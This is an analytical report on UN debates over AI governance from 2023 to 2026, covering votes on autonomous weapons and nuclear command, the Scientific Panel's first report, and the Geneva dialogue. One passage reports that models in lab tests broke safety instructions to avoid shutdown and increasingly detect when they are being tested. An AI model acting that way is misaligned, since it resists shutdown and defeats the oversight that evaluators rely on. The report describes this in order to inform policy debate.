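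In 2023, Austria and other supporters of a treaty took the subject to the Assembly, where no state has a veto. They built on a joint statement by 70 states in the First Committee a year earlier, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly called for new international law, and the Secretary-General wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026.

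None of the three resolutions would have banned a weapon. In the first, the Assembly asked only for opinions and a report. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the second mandated talks that included all states for the first time. Human Rights Watch (2024) described the 166 votes in favour as a record. In 2025 the sponsors shifted their focus back to Geneva and called on the parties there to finish the elements of an agreement.

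The United States supported the first resolution and opposed the third (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against the third. Britain and France voted for it, and China abstained, as it had in 2023. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few armed forces would want one. For example, a weapon counts only if nobody can switch it off after launch.

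Russia has long argued that the subject belongs in Geneva, where it can block a decision. That argument cannot fully explain the 2025 votes, because the resolution left the work in Geneva. Campaigners quoted in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) offer a simpler explanation, that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop these weapons.

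The experts in Geneva agreed on a text in early September 2026. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The First Committee voted again in late October. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports seven more states in favour than the coalition's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) did at the same stage a year earlier.

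At a week-long conference in November, Brazil, Mexico, Austria and four other countries proposed formal negotiations, but the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. It remains open whether any future rules will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, but it missed the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline.

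National policy has changed even less. The American military's directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, before the Assembly's first resolution. The majority could still start treaty talks in New York, as it did on tax. With more than 160 votes, it would easily win the vote to open them, but the treaty might bind only countries that were not planning to build the weapons.

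### Military AI and the American change of side

South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored a broader resolution on AI in the military domain. When the committee first voted on it in 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi also opposed it. China neither opposed the text nor abstained.

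The text had barely changed in between. Lee (2025), in *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*, reports that the new version had 64 co-sponsors and that its main additions were a reference to the Secretary-General's report and a plan for informal exchanges, which produce no obligations. The American reversal therefore reflects the change of government in Washington much more than anything the sponsors did.

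The United States said in its *Explanation of vote* that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralized control over AI and over American "warfighters". It called any attempt to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty", and offered to discuss the subject with other countries elsewhere. In the same statement it joined the consensus on a UN process for cybersecurity, despite objecting to parts of it, so it was evidently willing to accept UN talks on a sensitive technology other than AI.

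Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, treats the resolution as part of a pioneering effort to understand the military uses of AI. That is a fair description of its purpose, and it shows how little the United States was refusing. A government might still vote against the resolution if it feared that a first step towards regulation would make later steps harder to stop.

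### AI in nuclear command and control

Mexico introduced the nuclear resolution. According to Reaching Critical Will, the resolution expresses concern that AI could distort decisions and raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. In its first paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The strongest wording in the 2024 civilian resolutions' requests to states was "calls upon".

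The second paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI-integrated systems will not, on their own, start a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also urges them to implement those policies and to tell other states, voluntarily and without harming national security, how they are doing so.

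Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not. The 118 votes in favour were 93% of the votes cast for or against, but 61% of the membership. The 44 abstentions would weaken any claim that the resolution reflects a general legal belief.

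The Western opponents said they already did what the Assembly was demanding. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given also on behalf of Britain and the United States, they repeated their commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Their stated objection was that the resolution included too little about the benefits of AI. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, suggests that the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain them.

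ORF's explanation is more convincing, because a missing sentence about benefits seems a small reason for a state to oppose its own policy. The resolution also covers more than the launch decision. American, Chinese and Russian writings all discuss using AI for early warning and to support commanders. An officer who orders a launch after a false warning from an AI system is still formally in control. If nuclear-armed states had to explain how control works in practice, they would expose that problem and reveal facts they normally keep secret.

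The main pledges on human control came before the resolution. Britain, France and the United States had used almost the same words in 2022, and China and the United States made their joint statement in November 2024. The Assembly cites that statement in the resolution's preamble and urges others to follow. So far the nuclear powers have mostly influenced the Assembly, rather than the reverse. The vote brought one small gain by making the Trump administration explain its position and put its support for human control on the public record.

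The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that began in September 2026. In early December 2026, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of those weapons, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

### The vote of 12 February 2026

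Secretary-General António Guterres published a list of 40 names for the Scientific Panel on 4 February, and eight days later the Assembly met to approve it. The American representative asked for a recorded vote on the appointment, which might otherwise have passed without one. According to the United Nations account, she expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both it and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

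According to the Associated Press, the speaker was Lauren Lovelace, who also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the selection of the Panel had not been transparent.

The Panel can only assess existing research and may not prescribe policy, so the charge of overreach is weak as a description of it, but makes more sense as a warning about what might follow. The complaint about transparency is a little stronger, because the Assembly received a finished list that it could only accept or reject as a whole. Guterres did say, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

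The General Assembly accepted the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The group of developing countries and Mexico regretted that anyone had called a vote.

Of the 119 votes for or against, 98% were in favour. The 117 supporters made up 61% of the 193 members, because 72 states took no recorded position. The list would have passed even if a two-thirds majority, or 80 votes, had been required. If all 72 had voted against, it would still have passed by 117 to 74, but without a two-thirds majority.

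There is no good reason to count the 72 states that did not vote as opponents. Attendance is often poor outside the busy autumn weeks, and states with large unpaid dues can lose their vote. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026), an official list of results, shows 129 states taking part in a budget vote in April and 152 in a March vote to create International Coffee Day, which drew 150 in favour. The Panel had overwhelming support among the relatively few governments present.

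The coffee vote points to a second difficulty, which is that states sometimes oppose even harmless-sounding texts. One state voted against the coffee text, and the Swiss list contains many others like it that passed with one, two or three votes against. In October 2026 the United States alone opposed a First Committee draft on the illegal trade in small arms, which passed by 178 to 1 after four years of consensus, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). American diplomats were breaking consensus on so many subjects that their vote on the Panel is only slight evidence that Washington feared its influence.

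### Ukraine, the allies and the seats

Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, not because of the American argument. Its representative supported the Panel but cited Neznamov's close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose him separately. The UN's account includes no explanation from Tunisia, which also abstained.

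Almost none of the United States' usual partners took its side. European and Asian allies voted in favour, alongside Russia and China. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other states, among them Australia, Canada, South Korea and Israel, although Israel had sided with the United States in all three military votes in December. Britain asked the members to agree on working methods and publish them. These governments wanted an independent source of evidence, and supporting one required little of them. But they didn't support every UN role in AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the European Union also objected to a draft on AI governance, which a committee approved by only 79 to 57.

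China's representative asked the Panel's members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. This focus matches what many developing countries want, and it would also leave the Panel less time to examine the risks of Chinese models.

The list of Panel members published by IISD (2026) covers 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 countries have one. Members from China and the United States, the two leading developer states, therefore fill four of the 40 seats. Americans could serve despite their government's objection because members serve as individuals.

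The American members are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, retired from the University of Colorado, who studies how computers can represent the meaning of words. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, who founded the cloud-computing business of Alibaba, one of China's main AI developers. Of the four, Wang has the closest connection to a company that builds leading models.

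### Money, information and attention

The majority could appoint the Panel by vote over the objection of the most important developer state, but it could not make that state fund the Panel, give it information or heed it.

American money matters because the founding resolution gave the Panel no budget of its own. The United States is charged 22% of the UN's regular budget, or roughly $760 million for 2026. It is by far the largest debtor, and by February 2026 it owed that budget about $2.2 billion, including the year's new dues. Article 19 would eventually take away its General Assembly vote, but that threat is mild because the United States is being outvoted anyway.

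The shortage affects the whole organisation. IISD reports that the Assembly approved a budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about $270 million less than the year before, and abolished 2,900 posts. On 1 December 2025 governments owed the UN $1.586 billion, 46% of the new budget. The American delegation praised the cuts and said it expected more in 2027 and 2028.

None of this gives the United States a veto over the Panel. The Secretariat had estimated the extra cost of the two AI bodies at no more than $100,000 a year, excluding travel. That is about 0.003% of the 2026 budget, and the UN can find it even in a bad year. The Panel's members have other jobs, so they depend on staff to search the literature, organise meetings and check drafts, and the UN may find it harder to spare those staff. Friendly governments can fill part of the gap. On the day of the vote, Spain offered to host the Panel's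 first in-person meeting.

The American withdrawals from other bodies have a more indirect effect. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, one of the agencies that reviewed the Scientific Panel's candidates, at the end of December 2026. The Scientific Panel has individual members and no member states, so the United States cannot leave it in the same way, but can ignore it.

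Information may be harder to replace than money. No UN rule obliges the US government institute that tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to share its results with the Panel.

Later in February, Kratsios told delegates at an AI summit in India that AI governance "must be local" and repeated that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). This time he left out the qualifying words about centralized control.

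## July 2026: the panel's first report and the Geneva dialogue

The Scientific Panel, whose membership the United States had voted against in February, published its first report on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. It was the General Assembly majority's first chance to present the developer states with an assessment by its own experts and ask how they intended to respond.

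### Forty authors and three months

The Panel first met in March 2026. Its preliminary report describes three months of work, including a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Bengio led the work with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. At the launch, Ressa said that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

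The report covers seven domains. Most of the material on dangerous models is in the three domains on AI science and its likely course, security and the environment, and governance and reliability. The other four cover uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; human rights, information and democracy; and culture, personal autonomy and child safety.

The Panel had no budget of its own and relied on cash or help in kind from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation with roots in the technology industry. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its job without them. The American arrears therefore did not stop the first report, but the Panel now depends on a few donors.

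All 40 members support the report as what they call a "broad consensus", though they do not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most disputed findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The members include Americans and Chinese, so an official in Washington or Beijing who dismisses the report's warnings is also dismissing the views of compatriots.

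### Faster agents, weak methods of control

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. To show how quickly agents are improving, the Panel uses a measure from METR, a non-profit research group. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The Panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months, and that the pace has picked up since late 2024. At that rate, a task length of one hour would grow to roughly three to eight hours in a year.

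The Panel expected that, if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By December 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Panel also cited reports that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further, which would leave even less time to develop safeguards.

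Methods of control have not kept up. The United Nations report states that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a good result may show only how a model behaves when it detects one. Human reviewers may not solve the problem even if they check every step.

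The Panel criticizes the fact that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own models. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo independent assessment. This passage is probably the most useful one for states that do not develop advanced AI, because it identifies a missing rule that the United States or China could adopt.

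Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The same ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, and the Panel observes that developers play a decisive role in such safety decisions.

The Panel warns briefly and cautiously of catastrophic outcomes, without giving a probability or date. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered biological agents, though the size of the danger remains poorly understood. It does not cover chemical and biological risks in the military domain, which is outside its mandate.

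### How the Panel handles uncertainty

The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may act too late if they wait for it. This argument favours earlier action, though it does not establish how strong early evidence must be to justify a costly rule.

The report lists seven areas in which the Panel cannot draw confident conclusions, including biological misuse and the real-world effect of existing governance measures. The evidence it cites on jobs conflicts. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. Economic forecasts vary even more, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply.

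The IPCC, the climate panel, attaches graded terms such as "high confidence" to its findings, whereas the AI panel mostly writes that something "may" or "could" happen. Its report shows that the members take both loss of control and biological misuse seriously, but not which they consider more likely. This makes the report less useful to a government deciding what to regulate first.

At the launch, Bengio explained the uncertainty by describing three scenarios. Progress could stall as early as the next month, continue at its present exponential rate, or accelerate as AI systems take over AI research. Some people in the companies thought this acceleration might be only 18 months to two years away. Bengio was agnostic about that forecast but argued that governments should choose policies that would work in any of the scenarios.

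### Why the co-chairs declined to recommend policy

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked what governments should do. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. He pointed out that the US government had withdrawn Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models and had restored them only the night before. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it made no prescriptions.

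A reporter from AFP objected that the IPCC had also spent years describing a problem without enough result. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy separate. Members can still argue for policies as individuals, as he and Ressa do.

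Both of the Panel's co-chairs said that policy belonged to the Global Dialogue. This is a good way to protect the Panel's credibility, but the Dialogue cannot settle policy questions either, and its Geneva meeting could produce only a summary by the Dialogue's own co-chairs. Neither body was therefore going to ask the United States or China for a particular safeguard that July.

The Panel did not fully follow its own rule. Its members write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that agentic AI "demands action". They also suggest that international coordination on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. In Geneva, Bengio told governments that he thought the present path was seriously dangerous and that they needed to wake up. An American official could quote some of this to accuse the Panel of overreach, although none of it singles out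 a developer state.

### The dispute over independence

On 8 July, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden challenged the Panel on its independence, which its co-chairs had been protecting. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the Panel had asked the public to trust its members without showing why the public should. They stressed that they had no evidence that companies or governments had captured the Panel.

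Their strongest complaint concerns money and personal interests. The Panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the Panel does not publish their individual declarations, so outsiders cannot assess them. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, keeps its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Outside scrutiny matters because some Panel members have private-sector backgrounds, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

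The authors also object that the Panel criticises companies for assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on figures from developers or groups close to them. The passage on Mythos supports this objection, since it cites Anthropic's own announcement. But the Panel has no right to test models itself, so it often has no better source. It could at least mark which findings depend on a company's account of its own product.

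Another complaint is that the Panel plays down disagreement. Its mandate includes documenting disagreements among scientists, and 40 experts from different fields must have had some. Ressa's description of the negotiations suggests that the Panel softened or dropped the more contested findings. If so, governments received the warnings that every member could accept but did not learn how many members would have gone further.

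Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research interests of some prominent Panel members, and gives less space to harms from existing systems. Much of the report concerns inequality, neglected languages, deepfakes, children and work. Tucker and colleagues are right, though, that the Panel does not explain how it chose or ranked its topics.

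They also say it is unclear whether governments can filter the Panel's findings. The founding resolution requires no government approval of the text, and the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content. Its members have promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. UN University staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on substance. The Panel does not seem to have answered the article directly, so these safeguards are the closest thing to a reply. They protect fairly well against interference by states but do little about members' financial interests.

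The article proposes five remedies:

- a published method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions
- records of how the members deliberated
- an open account of their disagreements
- full declarations of interests and funding, with a standing committee on conflicts
- pooled funding, and a firmer separation from the UN's digital office, which has policy aims of its own

The Panel could adopt the first three itself, but the last two need action by governments and the UN Secretariat. Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the article is not an argument against having one.

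Distance from states may also reduce the Panel's political legitimacy. Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Panel has to balance independence and expertise with political legitimacy. Those countries' governments have a stake in the Panel's work partly because they appointed its members through the Assembly. Publishing members' interests would not weaken that stake, and it would remove an easy excuse for any government that wanted to ignore the findings.

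### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives higher figures, more than 170 countries and 4,200 people, which may be based on registrations.

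The turnout did widen the discussion. Only 75 member states had joined any of the seven AI initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted in 2024. If each of the 163 delegations in Geneva represented a UN member state, at least 88 came from countries that had joined none.

The meeting opened with a ten-minute performance that combined music, AI agents and robotics. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* schedules an hour after the speeches for the Panel to present its report, then two hours for senior government speakers and one for companies, researchers and campaigners. If 60 ministers had shared the two hours equally, each would have had two minutes.

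The organisers grouped the resolution's seven topics into four thematic discussions, and governments and others signed up in advance to speak in them. The sessions on AI's opportunities and on the divides between countries ran at the same time, so a delegation with one AI specialist had to choose between them. The second-day discussion of safe, secure and trustworthy AI lasted just under three hours, according to the United Nations' recording, *Thematic discussion 3*. The meeting ended with a plenary called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", on how the many existing AI forums might fit together.

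At the opening, Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, answered the American charge that the UN was exceeding its mandate. She cited the Charter's commitment to cooperation on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. That commitment is a reasonable basis for holding a discussion, which was all that the Dialogue's mandate required of governments.

### The American and Chinese speakers

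Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation and report that she emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The US government had stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, so sending an official was a small step towards engagement. But these points did not address the Panel's concerns about testing and control.

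China sent its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, who spoke in the session on divides between countries. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), Jia called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. That definition would appeal to governments that wanted both American and Chinese technology, and would help Chinese companies keep their customers.

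Neither speaker was a minister, although more than 60 ministers attended. China supported the UN process much more warmly, but in the published accounts neither country offered to require a test, disclose safety results or limit a model. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, came closer to addressing such measures when he warned of a race to the bottom and asked for an independent scientific baseline.

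### What governments ranked first

Before the meeting, the organisers consulted governments and other groups for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The ranking shows which topics governments named most often, but not what they would give up for them. According to the question reproduced in the OECD's submission (2026), respondents could choose up to four of the seven topics as priorities for urgent action and for their own engagement, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. If, say, 90% of governments had chosen the first and 80% the second, at least 70% would have chosen both.

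It still suggests that an Assembly majority, if it had to choose, would probably press for money, computing power, training and access to technology. The South Centre, the think tank of developing countries, made similar requests for capacity-building, financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). A developer state can meet such requests without changing how it tests or releases its most capable models.

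Some forms of help could increase the risk. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let poorer countries adapt AI to their own languages and keep sensitive data at home. But the United Nations report notes that users can also remove the safeguards from these models, and that the developer cannot then monitor or stop them. A majority would have good reasons to ask the United States and China for more open-weight models, but granting the request might make dangerous capabilities harder to contain.

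Capacity-building can also improve safety if it funds people and institutions that test AI. The Panel suggests national or regional safety institutes and placements that give regulators technical experience. A country with such an institute could check how a model behaves in local languages, where safeguards often work less well. It would still need the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model in depth or before release, so a majority that wanted to reduce risk could ask for access to closed models as well as funding.

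Groups outside government made a more direct proposal. In its April submission, the Global South Alliance (2026) asked the Dialogue to agree on "AI red lines", uses that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. The governments' ranking therefore should not be read as the views of everyone in poorer countries.

### The Co-Chairs' Summary and the Secretary-General's proposals

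The Dialogue's formal result was a summary by its two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. According to the abstract in the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that countries need capacity as well as access to benefit from AI. The second is that large gaps in infrastructure, skills and computing power call for sustained investment and cooperation. The third is that human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

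None of the four areas includes a specific action for developer states to take on dangerous models. The closest is the call for investment and for "access to relevant technologies and resources", which is about how AI is distributed. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is not one of the four areas, although it had its own session and was the first choice of most groups outside government. The abstract says only that countries should weigh opportunities against risks.

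The fourth area does conflict with the American position, since the co-chairs describe the UN as a "distinctive convening platform" for work on AI governance. But governments did not have to approve the Summary, so the United States did not accept that description by attending. Nor did China accept a duty to provide technology, although its ambassador had asked for more capacity-building.

Speaking for himself as Secretary-General, António Guterres went further than the Summary in his opening speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The table compares his main proposals with the four areas of convergence.

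| Guterres's proposal | Who would have to act | Closest point in the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to check their risks | Developer states and their companies | Weighing opportunities against risks |
| AI Child Safety Pledge | Companies | Protecting children, with no pledge |
| Global Fund for AI | Donors | Sustained investment, with no fund |
| Disclosure of AI's environmental footprint, and renewable power for all data centres by 2030 | Companies | None |
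| A legal ban on autonomous weapons | All states, through a treaty | None, because the Dialogue excludes military AI |

The first proposal comes closest to a risk choice, but Guterres did not say what the baselines would contain or who would enforce them. The child safety pledge is more concrete. Companies would test any system a child can use, with independent oversight; prevent it from making sexual images of children; and have it connect a child in distress to a human. Taken literally, the testing rule would cover most public chatbots. But the tests would look for harm to children and could miss a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or escape human control.

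Neither the pledge nor the fund was ready. When a reporter asked at a press briefing that day whether the pledge was open for endorsement, Tammsaar praised the initiative and expressed hope for tangible results but named no signatories, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Baerbock could not give a figure for the fund. López pointed instead to a new AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and others can list existing projects and look for partners.

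### A first opening, or two days of speeches

Two weeks after the meeting, the Brookings Institution and a European partner held a discussion of the summer's AI summits, with the speakers' names withheld. According to a summary by Tanner and colleagues, more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Several thought the Panel had given the UN a way to discuss safety as well as capacity-building. Others found the Dialogue abstract and high-level, and saw no clear path forward while the UN was changing its leadership and the great powers were divided.

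Good evidence supports the favourable view. Most of the countries left out of earlier initiatives attended, and they had the same scientific report as the United States and China. López said that many governments had been eager to finally have a say. A minister who had never seen an independent account of how companies test their models could now use one in domestic law or in talks with a supplier.

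But although these governments could speak at the Dialogue, they could not make a developer state respond. They had no draft to amend or vote to win, and the next meeting was ten months away. Their first priority, capacity-building, also needed donors more than new rules. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case on risk. The published accounts record no change in either developer state's plans.

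Baerbock suggested at the press briefing that governments need not wait for all 193 member states to agree. She cited Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, which had let users make fake nude images of women and girls from ordinary photographs. By her account, the company disabled the feature soon after India made clear that the app could not otherwise operate there. India had a large market, and the harm was easy to see. A small country worried about a model's hidden capabilities would lack both advantages, though it might gain market power by joining other countries in setting the same condition for access.

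## July to December 2026: rival groupings, great-power talks and a split vote

Countries cooperated on AI in 2026, but often in groups that one of the two developer states had organised. The China-led World AI Cooperation Organization had 29 signatories by July, and the US-led Pax Silica had 24 by the end of June. In the autumn the United States and China discussed the dangers of AI with each other, and in November the General Assembly's majority on AI split over a Russian draft.

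### What Beijing and Washington offered

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the next conference, less than two weeks after the Geneva Dialogue, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials call the organization a platform for closer cooperation on innovation, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. China's planning agency also published an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

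For a non-developer state, this is mostly capacity-building, which governments had ranked first before Geneva. "Security governance" could help reduce risk, depending on what China includes in it. A Chinese research academy went a little further in July, calling on organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models. That partly addresses the Scientific Panel's complaint that developers largely test their own products, but shared benchmarks would not let a foreign government examine a Chinese model before release.

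The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. The department then offered three projects $1 million to $50 million each to build a system that certifies shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and speeds them through customs. The first trial will be in Panama's ports. None of this money, which could total at most $150 million, would pay for computing power in poorer countries.

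The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, has joined Pax Silica, and Taiwan, home of the chip manufacturer TSMC, endorsed its principles in a separate statement. They are among the few outside governments with real leverage over AI development. Now that both have sided with Washington on supply chains, they are less likely to use export policy to press the United States on safety, though neither had shown much sign of wanting to.

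Members of these groups can hope for technology, investment or a place in a supply chain. Tanner and colleagues describe no way for them to influence how the United States or China tests and releases models. The same is true of a third body from that summer, the AI for Good Global Commission, in which the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Togo and other countries sit with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The leaders have direct access to companies that make decisions about risk, but the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

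Countries can apparently join a developer state's group without sharing that state's view of the UN. El Salvador joined Pax Silica about ten days before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. Costa Rica, another new partner, provided one of the two ambassadors who negotiated the Panel and the Dialogue in 2025. Smaller countries also have a practical reason to keep several suppliers. Cameron Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued on 1 July that the temporary American embargo on Anthropic's newest models had badly damaged American hopes of exporting AI.

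### The September speeches

Each September, national leaders and ministers address the Assembly in its general debate. In 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) also quotes him as saying that more delegations addressed AI than climate change or human rights. The 194 delegations included observers as well as member states.

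The earlier debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so much of the increase would probably have happened without any UN work on AI. The number also measures attention rather than agreement. Rahman reported that many leaders treated AI as a question of governance, and concluded that this governance must serve developing countries and prevent a new divide. Governments don't have to agree on a text to give speeches, and they can call for governance without saying what they want the United States or China to do.

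*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a smaller group of 22 countries at the UN that month in a declaration calling for mandatory tests of frontier AI systems before release. The countries also raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The article gets some earlier UN history wrong, so its account of the declaration may also be unreliable. If it is right, the declaration asked for a choice about risk far more directly than any of the Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI, but only about one member state in nine supported it. The United States, China and Britain did not sign.

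### What the two powers discussed with each other

The two developer states held their own talks on AI risk at about the same time. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

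US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell which decisions it covers or whether the Chinese government understands it the same way.

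None of these reported terms refers to the Assembly, the Panel or the demands of other states. Public accounts of such meetings are short, and a government may leave out an influence it would rather not admit. But each country has a good reason to want an incident channel even without UN pressure, because it could mistake an accident involving the other's AI for an attack. The language of human control isn't evidence of the Assembly's influence either, since Biden and Xi had used it for nuclear launches a year before the Assembly did.

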